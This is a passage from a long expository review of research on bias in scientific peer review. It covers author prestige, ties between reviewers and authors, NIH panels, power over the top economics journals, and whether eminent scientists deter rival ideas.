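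Earlier experiments mostly found similar results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which Okike and colleagues invented an orthopaedics paper and listed two former presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Reviewers who could see the names were significantly more favourable. In Rebecca Blank's study of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, however, authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were, but it made no significant difference for those at the top and the bottom.

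The most notorious experiment is harder to interpret. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve papers that prestigious psychology journals had already published, gave them invented authors at invented institutions, and sent them back to the same journals. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, and a second set of reviewers often disagrees with the first. When a machine-learning conference had two committees review some of its papers, the results implied that a repeat selection would have kept only 38 to 64 per cent of the accepted papers.

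*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. The study is observational, and conferences that hide names may differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that famous authors gain partly by displacing newcomers.

### Does a prize change how people read old papers?

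An author's status seems to sway readers of a published paper less than it sways reviewers, who have less to go on because no one has yet vouched for the manuscript. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators. An appointment brings prestige and a large research budget, so if the winners' later papers are well cited, the money may be the reason. Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked at papers the winners had published before their appointment, which the money could not have improved.

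They paired each of these papers with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not a Hughes appointment. The two papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with about the same number of authors, and had nearly the same citation history until the Hughes scientist's appointment. If readers judged papers only on their content, the two should have continued to receive similar numbers of citations.

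On average, the appointment produced only a small rise in citations, which soon faded. Papers that were already two or more years old showed no clear gain. But papers published in the year just before the appointment received about 24 more citations over ten years than their counterparts, which averaged 68. That is enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

The bonus was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers that covered new topics or drew on distant fields, and for winners who were younger or less cited. Readers seem to rely on an author's standing when they have little else to judge by.

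This study probably understates the effect of fame because its comparison scientists were also distinguished, whereas Huber and colleagues compared a laureate with a beginner. The estimate for the newest papers could instead be too high, since a paper less than a year old has little citation history to match on, and the institute may have picked people whose latest work was about to become widely cited. An early grant is a lesser honour, which may be why winning one did not improve later review scores in the six-funder replication.

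### Is it reasonable to trust a famous name?

Merton partly defended the Matthew effect on the grounds that a known name saves busy readers time. In *The role of the Matthew effect in science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens went further and argued that the extra credit may be fair, because colleagues trust a result more when it comes from someone with a strong record, which makes it more useful to them.

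There is a good statistical case for using names. Suppose that authors of a certain standing write papers of average quality *m*, and that a reviewer's own reading of a paper gives a score *s*, which is its true quality plus some error. The reviewer's best estimate of the quality is

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*m*,

where *w* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between papers. The correlation between two independent reviewers is a rough guide to *w*. At the computer science conference it was 0.38, so a lone reviewer there should have put only 38 per cent of the weight on his or her own reading and 62 per cent on what such authors usually produce.

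But a journal or conference collects several reviews. Four independent readings contain more information than one, so the right weight on the author's standing falls to (1 − *w*)/(1 + 3*w*), or about 29 per cent. If each reviewer gives it 62 per cent, which would be sensible for a single review, averaging the four reports leaves it at 62 per cent, about twice what it should be. An editor who wants to take reputation into account would do better to hide the author's name from the reviewers and consider it once, at the end.

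The evidence only partly fits the time-saving argument. Smith's name made people somewhat more willing to read the paper, as the argument predicts, and the Hughes study found that status matters most when quality is uncertain. But the largest effect in the finance experiment was on the verdicts of people who had already agreed to read the whole manuscript, and a shortcut for choosing what to read does not explain why they found the same conclusions better supported under Smith's name.

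Reputation is also a less independent guide than the formula assumes. If earlier reviewers favoured an author because of his name, his record makes his papers look better than they are, and a reviewer who relies on it repeats their mistake.

### Friends or fellow believers?

Eminent scientists have many former students and co-authors, so it is easy to confuse favour towards the famous with favour towards friends. The best-known study of closeness comes from Sweden, and *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) summarises it along with several successors. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold reported that, in a competition for postdoctoral fellowships in medicine, applicants who shared an institution with a reviewer received a "friendship bonus" of 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten examined a round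 of the same competition held ten years later and found a bonus of 15 per cent on scores. Other researchers found similar favour among grant reviewers in Korea and promotion committees in Italy.

All of these judges had to predict how well someone would do. A reviewer who has worked near an applicant may know something useful that the application leaves out, so a higher score need not be a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for a setting where such private knowledge should matter less. They obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers only whether finished work is scientifically valid, not whether it is important or new.

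They measured closeness in steps. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors was one step away, a co-author of a co-author was two steps away, and everyone else was three or more. They converted recommendations into points, from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept", and compared reviewers of the same manuscript so that its quality could not explain differences in their scores.

Reviewers scored a manuscript about 0.11 points more favourably for each step closer they were to its authors. The model predicts that reviewers one step away recommend rejection 7 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those at least three steps away. Comparing reviewers across different manuscripts gave an effect about twice as large, partly because closer reviewers tended to get better papers. Reviewers of the same manuscript disagreed a great deal, but closeness explains less than 1 per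 cent of the variation in their scores.

Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that nepotism is the main cause. They think reviewers favour members of their own "school of thought", meaning researchers who share their views on disputed questions of theory and method. Crane uses "school" more narrowly, for a group with a leader and disciples. A neuroscientist who thinks that recording single neurons reveals little about the brain will find fault with many papers based on such recordings, whoever wrote them. People who agree on such questions also tend to write papers together.

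Their main argument is that the scores of reviewers two steps away fit shared views better than nepotism. Co-authors scored manuscripts 0.14 points higher than co-authors of co-authors did, and those in turn scored them 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers. Someone two steps away has little to gain from doing the author a favour, so an effect caused by nepotism should mostly disappear after the first step, while one caused by shared views would fade more gradually. They add that *PLOS ONE* accepts about 70 per cent of submissions and has no fixed number of places, so reviewers have less reason to push a friend's paper ahead of a rival's.

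The argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out friendship. In a small field, a co-author's co-author is quite likely to be a former colleague too, or someone the reviewer meets every year at the same workshop. The journal also let authors suggest reviewers at the time, and authors had suggested more than half of the reviewers who were their past co-authors. People presumably suggest reviewers they expect to like the paper. Some of the apparent effect of closeness may therefore come from authors picking their friendliest co-authors, whether for personal or scientific reasons.

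Nor can the data show who was right, as the close reviewers may have been too generous or the distant ones too harsh.

If schools of thought matter, they can produce a Matthew effect even when reviewers ignore fame. An eminent scientist trains and works with more people, so an editor who picks any qualified expert is more likely to pick someone from that scientist's school. Authors from small schools will more often face reviewers who reject their methods.

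### Separating bias from expertise

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the panels of scientists that score grant applications at the NIH. She tried to measure both how much reviewers know about work close to their own and how far they favour it.

In the simple model in Li's 2013 draft, a reviewer sees an imperfect signal of an application's quality and advises the panel. If the application is outside his area, he recommends it when its expected quality exceeds *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. If it is in his own area, he also gains a personal benefit *B* from seeing it funded, so he recommends it when that quality exceeds *U* − *B*. His bias lowers the threshold for good and bad applications alike, while his expertise gives him a clearer signal, which helps good applications and hurts bad ones.

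In simplified form, the two can be estimated together as

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × closeness + *d* × quality × closeness.

Here *c* is the extra chance of success that closeness gives an application regardless of its quality, so it reflects bias. A positive *d* reflects expertise, because it means that panels with close reviewers are better at telling strong applications from weak ones.

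Li needed to know the quality of applications that had failed. The large NIH grants she studied require so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research even if they are rejected. She matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications to papers that the applicants published soon afterwards, before any grant money could have affected them, and counted those papers' citations.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of closeness with that of quality. Li therefore compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary members, though their credentials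 are similar.

The panels showed both bias and expertise. Having one more permanent member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 2.2 per cent, according to the published estimate that Teplitskiy and colleagues quote. The figure was 3.1 per cent in the 2013 draft, which Li equated to a quarter of a standard deviation in application quality. Li also found in the draft that the link between quality and funding was over 50 per cent stronger for applicants who worked in the same area as at least one permanent member.

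The reviewers' expertise helped slightly more than their bias hurt. Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In an interview for that article, she added that the bias may also do harm that the estimate leaves out, because students from minorities or rural universities may decide not to enter a field that looks like a club.

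A more basic worry is that Li measures quality by citations, which come largely from people in the same area. If a group of researchers overrates its own kind of work, that work will be well cited and the reviewers who chose it will look perceptive. Li also uses citations to measure closeness, which captures intellectual rather than personal ties, so her result is weak evidence about panels whose members socialise with the applicants.

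Knowing a subject well can even make reviewers harsher. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals at one university and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Experts may see more of a proposal's problems. The NIH reviewers could see them too, but they sat on panels that decided how much money their own areas received.

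### What recusal and blinding can fix

Recusal rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, commonly by requiring an applicant's doctoral supervisor and recent co-authors to step aside as reviewers. They do not prevent the favour that Teplitskiy and colleagues found between people two steps apart in the co-authorship network. Extending the rules that far would leave a small field with few qualified reviewers, if any.

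Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different clusters of co-authors, so that an editor hears from more than one school of thought. How well this works depends on what the editor does when the reviewers disagree. In *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025) used language models to help analyse 80,000 reviews of 28,000 manuscripts in engineering and the life sciences. They found that editors tended to side with the most negative reviewer.

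Based on the *PLOS ONE* figures, if reviewers decide independently, a manuscript with two close reviewers has about a 14 per cent chance that at least one will recommend rejection. The chance is 26 per cent with one close and one distant reviewer, and 37 per cent with two distant reviewers. A mixed panel therefore protects authors from small schools only if editors are willing to overrule a recommendation to reject.

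Blinding is the better remedy for favouring famous authors. Huber and colleagues call it a minimum requirement for unbiased review, and their results and those from the computer science conference support using it for papers. Blinding did not noticeably stop reviewers at the conference from declaring conflicts of interest. Of the 121 double-blind reviewers, 47 declared one, compared with 59 of the 121 who could see authors' names, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

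The main weakness of double-blind review is that reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that correctly attributed 40 to 50 per cent of anonymous papers, and 80 per cent of those by people with at least a hundred earlier publications. Blinding therefore works least well for the authors whose names would influence reviewers most. Preprints, which authors post online before review, make guessing easier. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because anonymity had become hard to maintain. Huber and colleagues reply that an anonymous manuscript at least lets reviewers avoid learning who wrote it if they want to.

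IOP Publishing, a large physics publisher, strongly encouraged authors to remove their names from submissions but did not require it. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions to 57 of the publisher's journals, reports that more prestigious first authors were less likely to remove their names. Where this is common knowledge, a missing name hints that the author is not well known.

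Blinding cannot hide which school of thought a paper belongs to, because the paper's methods and assumptions reveal it. Blinding is also hard to apply to grants. NIH reviewers must score the applicant's qualifications and institution as well as the proposed research, so they need to know who is applying.

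## How concentrated is power over the leading economics journals?

In 2011, more than half of the board members of the five leading economics journals had doctorates from six American universities. Publishing in those journals strongly affects who gets a permanent job. Researchers with access to one journal's rejected submissions found that authors with ties to the editor did better than similar authors without them. It is less clear whether editors choose worse papers as a result, because the citation evidence is mixed.

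Economics is probably the best-measured case of a tightly knit scientific elite. The discipline has tens of thousands of members, but a few journals matter far more than the rest. Most economists post their CVs online, so researchers can trace who studied and worked with whom.

### What the top five are worth

Economists call *Econometrica*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Journal of Political Economy* the "top five". In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2020) followed the careers of economists whom the 35 top-ranked American departments had hired on the tenure track, the probationary period before a permanent post. They reported in a 2018 summary that economists with three top-five papers received tenure at more than four times the rate of those with similar numbers of papers in other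 journals.

Better research could explain some of that. But Heckman and Moktan also sorted the economists by citations, and someone in the least-cited quarter with two top-five papers had a better chance of tenure than someone in the most-cited quarter with none, according to the American Economic Association's *The tyranny of the top five* (2020).

They also asked junior economists to imagine two candidates with the same number and quality of papers, only one of whom had published in the top five. Respondents at the ten best departments put the chance that the top-five candidate would be the one to get tenure at 89 per cent. The survey measures beliefs, and tenure committees may see merits in a paper that citations miss, so the value of the top-five label itself is uncertain. The beliefs still matter because they give young economists who hold them a reason to write what top-five editors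 like.

Publication in a top-five journal is not a very reliable sign of a paper's influence. The median article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which is outside the top five, drew more citations than the median article in the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies* combined. Nine journals outside the top five published about 30 per cent of the most-cited 1 per cent of articles in Heckman and Moktan's data.

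Top-five authorship looks increasingly concentrated. Ricardo Dahis calculates, in a paper listed in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Sociology of Economics* (2026), that the top 1 per cent of authors received 38 per cent of the credit for top-five papers in 1990 and 78 per cent in 2025. But the number of economists grew almost sixfold over the period, and the newcomers mostly publish in lower-ranked journals. The top 1 per cent therefore also grew almost sixfold, and its average member's share of the credit fell by about two-thirds.

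### Who edits them?

*Who are the Gatekeepers of Economics?* (Baccini and Re, 2025), the broadest recent count, covers the editorial boards of 1,516 economics journals in 2019. The boards had more than 44,000 members from 142 countries, but Baccini and Re conclude that men at elite American universities mostly govern the system. Social Science Space's *Mapping the Connections* (2025) describes a study of 4,868 editors-in-chief in which leading American and British universities also had a large presence in political science and education.

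The most detailed count for the top five journals comes from Ductor and Visser (2022). *Concentration of power at the editorial boards of economics journals* traced the boards of 106 journals from 1990 to 2011. In 2011, 53 per cent of top-five board members had doctorates from Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley or Chicago. Their employers were more varied, and the largest, the London School of Economics, employed 8 per cent of them. Between 1990 and 2011, the share working in the United States fell from 71 to 66 per cent, while the share who had trained there rose from 74 to 79 per cent.

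The boards also overlap. In a typical year, 62 per cent of top-five board members held at least one other editorial position among the 106 journals, compared with 23 per cent of board members in general. But most of these positions were associate editorships, whose holders mainly referee papers. In 22 years, only one person ran a top-five journal and another journal at the same time.

Editors make the final decisions, and they are a much smaller and more concentrated group than the boards. *Social Ties in Academia* (Colussi, 2018) covers the 42 editors who ran four of the top five journals (all but the *Review of Economic Studies*) between 2000 and 2006. The six universities named above employed 56 per cent of them. The same six employed only about 23 per cent of top-five board members in 2011, according to Ductor and Visser's figures. The years and journals differ, but the gap is large enough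 to suggest that counting whole boards understates how concentrated power is in a few departments.

Two of the top five journals are house journals, each of which a university runs and largely staffs. *Network analysis of "top-five" economics journals* (Galofré-Vilà, 2026) lists six past editors of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* from Harvard and six of the *Journal of Political Economy* from Chicago. The other three draw on more departments. In Colussi's data, about 10 per cent of the *Journal of Political Economy*'s authors worked at Chicago, roughly twice Chicago's share at the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*.

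Galofré-Vilà also found that more than 40 per cent of the 7,628 top-five articles from 2000 to 2024 had an author at one of nine elite American universities. There are signs that authorship is spreading to more institutions. In 2000–2004, 92 institutions had at least five top-five papers, and in 2020–2024, 190 did. Some of that growth reflects extra space in the journals, since the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy* both became monthly in between.

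Long service can also concentrate power. Ductor and Visser found that journals whose board members stayed a year longer had about 16 per cent less impact on average. But the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has the longest-serving board of the top five and is the most cited of them, so the association is weak evidence about any particular journal.

### What changes when a colleague becomes editor?

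Departments that supply editors also employ productive economists, so a high share of papers from an editor's department does not show that the editor favours colleagues. In *Networks and productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014) addressed this problem by studying what happens when editors change, using more than 50,000 articles from 30 economics and finance journals.

Harvard, for instance, had an editor at *Econometrica* from 1996 to 1999 but none in the three years before. Brogaard and colleagues compared a department's papers in a journal while it had an editor there with its papers there at other times, allowing two years for a paper to appear. They also adjusted for changes in the department's overall output, the journal's size, and any lasting match between department and journal, such as the department's long-standing strength in the journal's subject.

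A department published about twice as many papers in a journal while one of its members was editor. A 2012 draft paper shows that the number rises when the editor arrives and drops in the year after he leaves, while the department's output in other journals stays about the same. If the department were simply getting better at the journal's subject, the number would not change so sharply.

Brogaard and colleagues attributed the extra papers to the editor's colleagues. Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, checked who had written them. In their data on 106 journals, a department without a member on a journal's board published about 0.53 papers a year there, and a department with one published about 0.16 more. Board members themselves wrote or co-wrote 73 per cent of these extra papers. Their colleagues wrote the rest, which amounts to one extra paper every 23 years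 for each department and journal. When Ductor and Visser restricted the analysis to 28 of the 30 journals in the original study, board members had written essentially all of the extra papers.

The main beneficiaries therefore seem to be the board members and their co-authors, while most departmental colleagues gain little. Board members may receive more lenient treatment, or they may just send more of their work to a journal they know well.

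In the four journals Colussi studied, 43 per cent of 1,620 articles had an author with a tie to someone then editing the journal, as a former colleague, former student, fellow doctoral student or co-author. The figure was 9 per cent in the 30 journals Brogaard and colleagues studied, partly because they counted only current colleagues and past co-authors. Neither percentage measures favouritism, because when authors and editors come from the same few departments, many of them will have ties even if editors choose papers blindly.

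Colussi therefore also compared the same people's output when their contact was an editor and when he was not. During the editor's term, his former students published about 14 per cent more articles in the journal, and his faculty colleagues published about 8 per cent more, or roughly one extra paper every two years. The estimate for students is only just distinguishable from chance, and fellow doctoral students and co-authors showed no clear gain. Colussi points out that he could not observe submissions. Authors may send more papers to a journal when they know the editor, and the editor may treat those papers like any others.

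### Eight thousand submissions to one journal

Separating those explanations requires records of the papers a journal rejected. *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing* (Carrell, Figlio and Lusher, 2024) uses such records from the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading journal for research on topics such as labour and education. The data cover nearly 8,000 submissions between 2007 and 2018. The journal accepts about 6 per cent of submissions, and its editors reject just over two-thirds without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection). Editors and reviewers can see authors' names.

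The study uses fixed effects, a statistical method that restricts comparisons to cases with something in common. Editor fixed effects compare papers handled by the same editor, so a lenient editor who knows many authors does not create a false pattern. Reviewer fixed effects compare reports by the same reviewer, and paper fixed effects compare reviewers of the same paper. Suppose one reviewer attended the author's doctoral programme and recommends a revision, while another did not and recommends rejection. They read the same manuscript, so its quality cannot explain the disagreement, and the reviewer fixed effects account for the possibility that the first reviewer is lenient with everyone.

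The table gives the estimated gains from ties, in percentage points, reported in Carrell and colleagues' 2023 draft. Overall, about 37 per cent of submissions were sent to reviewers, and about 45 per cent of reviews were positive, meaning the reviewer did not recommend outright rejection. The co-authorship rows compare authors with those at least four co-authorship steps away.

| Author's tie to the editor or reviewer | Passing the desk | Positive review |
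|---|---|---|
| Same doctoral programme | +5.2 | +6.2 |
| Past or present colleagues | +4.6 | +3.7 |
| Same NBER programme | +12.2 | +2.3 (unclear) |
| Co-authors | +26.5 | +9.6 |
| Co-author of a co-author | +13.7 | −2.0 (unclear) |
| Three steps apart | +7.4 | +0.5 (unclear) |

The abstract of the 2024 version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reports the same pattern. Ties of all four kinds help authors avoid desk rejection, and a shared doctoral programme or employer also helps with reviewers.

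Apart from co-authorship, the largest gain, 12.2 points, comes from sharing a programme with the editor at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that groups its affiliated economists into programmes by subject. Carrell and colleagues controlled for whether an author was an NBER affiliate, so this gain is separate from any benefit of affiliation itself. A shared programme is partly a social tie and partly a shared subject, and an editor may find papers on that subject more interesting or easier to judge.

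The gains overlap, so they should not be added together. When Carrell and colleagues estimated them all at once, the NBER gain fell to 9.3 points, and the gains from a shared doctoral programme and from past colleagues fell to 3.4 and 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The co-authorship gains hardly changed.

The evidence on editors is weaker than the evidence on reviewers in one respect. Only one editor decides whether a paper passes the desk, so Carrell and colleagues could not use paper fixed effects for that decision. They instead adjusted for authors' publication records, the rank of their departments and similar facts. If an editor's contacts write better papers than their CVs suggest, some of the gain at the desk reflects quality. They tested the adjustment by using it for reviewers in place of paper fixed effects and found similar or somewhat larger gains from ties, so it seems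 to capture most of the relevant differences between papers.

Ties still matter after the reviews arrive. Among papers with equally favourable reviews, a shared NBER programme raised the chance of acceptance by another 15 points. Editors also did not appear to discount praise from reviewers who had ties to the author.

High-status editors and reviewers also favored authors who shared their status. Editors who had published in the top five journals were 4.5 percentage points more likely to send out a paper for review if its author had published there too, and reviewers at higher-ranked departments were harsher on authors from lower-ranked ones. The top five therefore influence what lower-ranked journals publish.

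### Do editors choose better papers or just friends' papers?

Brogaard and colleagues believed that editors use inside knowledge to find good papers that an outsider would think too risky. In their 2012 draft, papers by an editor's colleagues drew 10 to 20 per cent more citations than other papers in the same journal and year, even after adjustment for the department's usual quality. Excluding self-citations and citations from the same journal made little difference. In 2018 Heckman and Moktan thought the evidence was inconclusive but leaned towards a net benefit from editors' inside knowledge.

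Later work tends to suggest the opposite. Carrell and colleagues found that papers by an editor's co-authors received about 172 fewer citations than papers the same editor had accepted from more distant authors, and papers by authors two steps away from the editor received about 87 fewer. Ductor and Visser found that board members' single-authored papers received about 23 per cent fewer citations when they appeared in a journal whose board the author sat on. Papers by board members' colleagues showed no significant change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that editors find good papers by colleagues that others would miss.

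The 172 figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on only about seven papers. The journal accepted 6 per cent of nearly 8,000 submissions, and about 1.5 per cent of the papers it published had an author who had co-written with the editor. The result for two-step ties is probably more reliable because those ties are more common. Ties to reviewers were associated with slightly more citations, though that result is borderline.

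Part of the disagreement comes from what each study adjusts for. Carrell and colleagues ask whether a paper was cited less than its authors' records would predict. Authors with ties to editors tend to have strong records, so their papers can be well cited overall and still fall short of that prediction, as papers by authors who shared the editor's NBER programme did. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since Brogaard and colleagues still found a citation advantage in some analyses that compared papers only with others by the same author.

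Average citations are also a poor test of favouritism. Suppose an editor accepts strangers' papers if he expects at least 50 citations, but friends' papers if he expects at least 40. If his friends are unusually talented, half of their accepted papers might get 40 citations and half 100, for an average of 70, while the strangers' papers average 60. Yet he would reject a stranger's paper that he expected to get 45 citations and accept a friend's that he expected to get 40. An editor who holds everyone to the same standard could also publish friends' papers with a lower average, if his friends write fewer very famous papers. A fair test would compare the weakest papers an editor accepts from each group, but none of these studies does that directly.

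The claim that inside knowledge improves editors' choices now looks doubtful, but there is also little evidence that favouring contacts noticeably lowers the quality of journals. As with the NIH panels, bias and expertise can both influence the same decision.

### From one field journal to the discipline

Many of the editors and reviewers of the *Journal of Human Resources* have also worked for other journals. Twenty of its 37 editors had edited other journals, and its reviewers reported refereeing for 23 others on average. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers had refereed for a top-five journal. If these editors and reviewers favour people they know when working for one journal, they probably do so at others too.

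The size of the effect may still differ. Co-authorship ties with editors are more common at the top journals. In Colussi's four journals, 7.7 per cent of articles had an author who had written with the handling editor, five times the share at the *Journal of Human Resources*. That could reflect stronger favouritism or just more submissions from people who know the editors. Reviewing habits also vary between disciplines. Reviewers at *PLOS ONE*, unlike the economists, favoured authors two steps away.

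Favour towards connected authors at the desk also changes the outcome for fewer papers than the table might suggest. Only 2 to 3 per cent of author–editor pairs shared an NBER programme, so their 12.2-point gain accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the overall pass rate of 37 per cent. Just over a tenth of pairs were within three steps in the co-authorship network, and their gains account for roughly 1 point. Most of the inequality in who gets past the desk must have other causes, including differences in the quality of the work.

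Small preferences for graduates of an editor's own programme can still give a group an advantage when many editors come from the same few programmes, even if no editor thinks that group superior. Carrell and colleagues measured favour relative to the editor's own background, so their results don't show whether graduates of top programmes have an easier time in general. But 31 per cent of the editors in Colussi's data had doctorates from MIT. If the editors in that data behaved like those at the *Journal of Human Resources* and received papers at random, an MIT graduate would gain about 1.6 points at the desk on average (31 per cent of 5.2), and a graduate of a programme that had produced no editors would gain nothing.

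## Do leading scientists keep rival ideas out of their fields?

When an eminent life scientist dies, outsiders publish more in that scientist's speciality, and many of these papers are highly cited. The outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier mainly because competing with a famous scientist looked unpromising. Hardly any of the scientists who died had recently sat on grant panels or edited journals. By contrast, critics of the leading theory of Alzheimer's disease say its supporters kept them out of journals, grants and conferences. Their detailed accounts can't establish how much of this was unfair exclusion and how much was honest judgement about which ideas deserved money.

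### 452 deaths

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. But revolutions are rare, and scientists who ignore them put themselves at a disadvantage. Azoulay and colleagues thought leading scientists might have more influence over ordinary research, where no single result forces everyone to change direction.

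"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 12,935 elite academic life scientists, about 5 per cent of the workforce, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly. The timing of a death usually has nothing to do with the state of the research, whereas a scientist may retire because a topic has gone stale.

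Azoulay and colleagues defined each star's field without using citations or co-authorship, because those measures might have left out outsiders who ignored the star's work. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. They then used a search tool in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, to find other articles on similar topics from their keywords, titles and abstracts. They counted each set of related articles as one subfield.

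Ira Herskowitz, for example, was a biologist in San Francisco who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, and each paper defines a separate subfield. For one of these papers, on how budding yeast forms spores, the tool found 72 related articles.

The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. Azoulay and colleagues matched these to 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive, using papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. They then estimated

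expected papers per year = exp(*β*₁ × after + *β*₂ × after × died + other terms).

Here "after" is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it, and "died" is 1 for the subfields of stars who died. Living stars' subfields get the death date of the star they are matched to. The other terms control for lasting differences between subfields, their age and the general growth of science. The effect of a death is exp(*β*₂) − 1, the percentage change in a dead star's subfields beyond any change in the matched ones.

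After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Neither count includes the star's own papers. Both changes grew over time. Total output rose by about 5.2 per cent, which could be due to chance.

The 8.6 per cent increase is small in absolute terms. A subfield typically gets between three and four papers a year from people who never worked with the star, so the increase amounts to about one extra paper every three or four years. A star had about seven subfields on average, so the total is roughly two extra papers a year per star.

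### Who moves in?

The extra papers were more likely than usual to be highly cited. After a star's death, non-collaborators published 38 per cent more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent of biomedical articles of their year. The increase was 26 per cent for papers ranked between the top 1 and 5 per cent, and 13 per cent for those between the top 5 and 25 per cent. The number of papers in the less-cited three-quarters did not clearly change.

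Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's competitors to take over. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but used ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited earlier work in it did not rise. The newcomers rarely overturned the subfield's accepted ideas.

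It is harder to say whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done in other areas. In the 2018 revision of the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", though they thought stars were unlikely to be a net negative for science. They left the quoted phrase out of the published abstract and declined to draw policy conclusions.

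The ages of the stars also complicate the idea that they stay in their fields too long. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The effect for older stars was small and uncertain, perhaps because outsiders had already begun to enter their fields. Azoulay and colleagues add that some gatekeeping could even help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results.

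### Were outsiders deterred or blocked?

Few of the stars were in a position to keep outsiders out by rejecting their grant applications or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels, and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure deterred outsiders. Their main evidence is that the deaths of the most eminent stars drew in the most newcomers. They also looked at whether a star's surviving collaborators could keep a subfield closed. The table gives the change in papers by non-collaborators after a death, with subfields split at the median of each characteristic. The last five rows cover only the subfields of the more-cited stars.

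| Characteristic | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% |
| How tightly its authors cluster in co-authorship | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Number of collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% (unclear) |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH money | +19% | +9% |

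Outsiders entered less where the subfield was close-knit or where the star's collaborators had more power over money and publication. But these are correlations, and chance could explain several of the gaps, including those for close-knit subfields. The most striking row, on NIH panels, depends on a small group of 1,552 subfields where collaborators had enough seats to fall in the upper half. Azoulay and colleagues could not trace editorships across so many journals and years, so they used editorials as a rough substitute.

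The idea that the star deterred outsiders is an inference, since nobody asked them why they had stayed away. Some may have feared the star's disapproval, which would be similar to self-censorship. Others may have reasonably judged that a brilliant scientist with a large laboratory would get to the best results first. In that case, they would have stayed away even if nobody was suppressing rival ideas.

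Some outsiders may also have entered a subfield after its star died because there were now grants to win. The influx was concentrated where the star had held a lot of NIH funding, and non-collaborators' NIH grants in the subfield rose by about 12 per cent after the death.

The counts of panel members and editors also don't rule out blocking altogether. A star who holds no post can still review a rival's paper anonymously and recommend rejecting it. Former students who review may share the star's views on method, as reviewers at *PLOS ONE* probably did with authors close to them. The safest conclusion is that stars didn't need formal power to keep outsiders away.

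This evidence all comes from the academic life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues expect that after a leading scientist dies, insiders will do better in fields that depend on expensive shared equipment, and outsiders will enter more freely in fields where people work alone.

### The amyloid hypothesis

The subfields in that study had only about 76 papers each by the time the star scientist died. In Alzheimer's research, by contrast, critics complain that supporters of one theory dominated work on an entire disease for decades.

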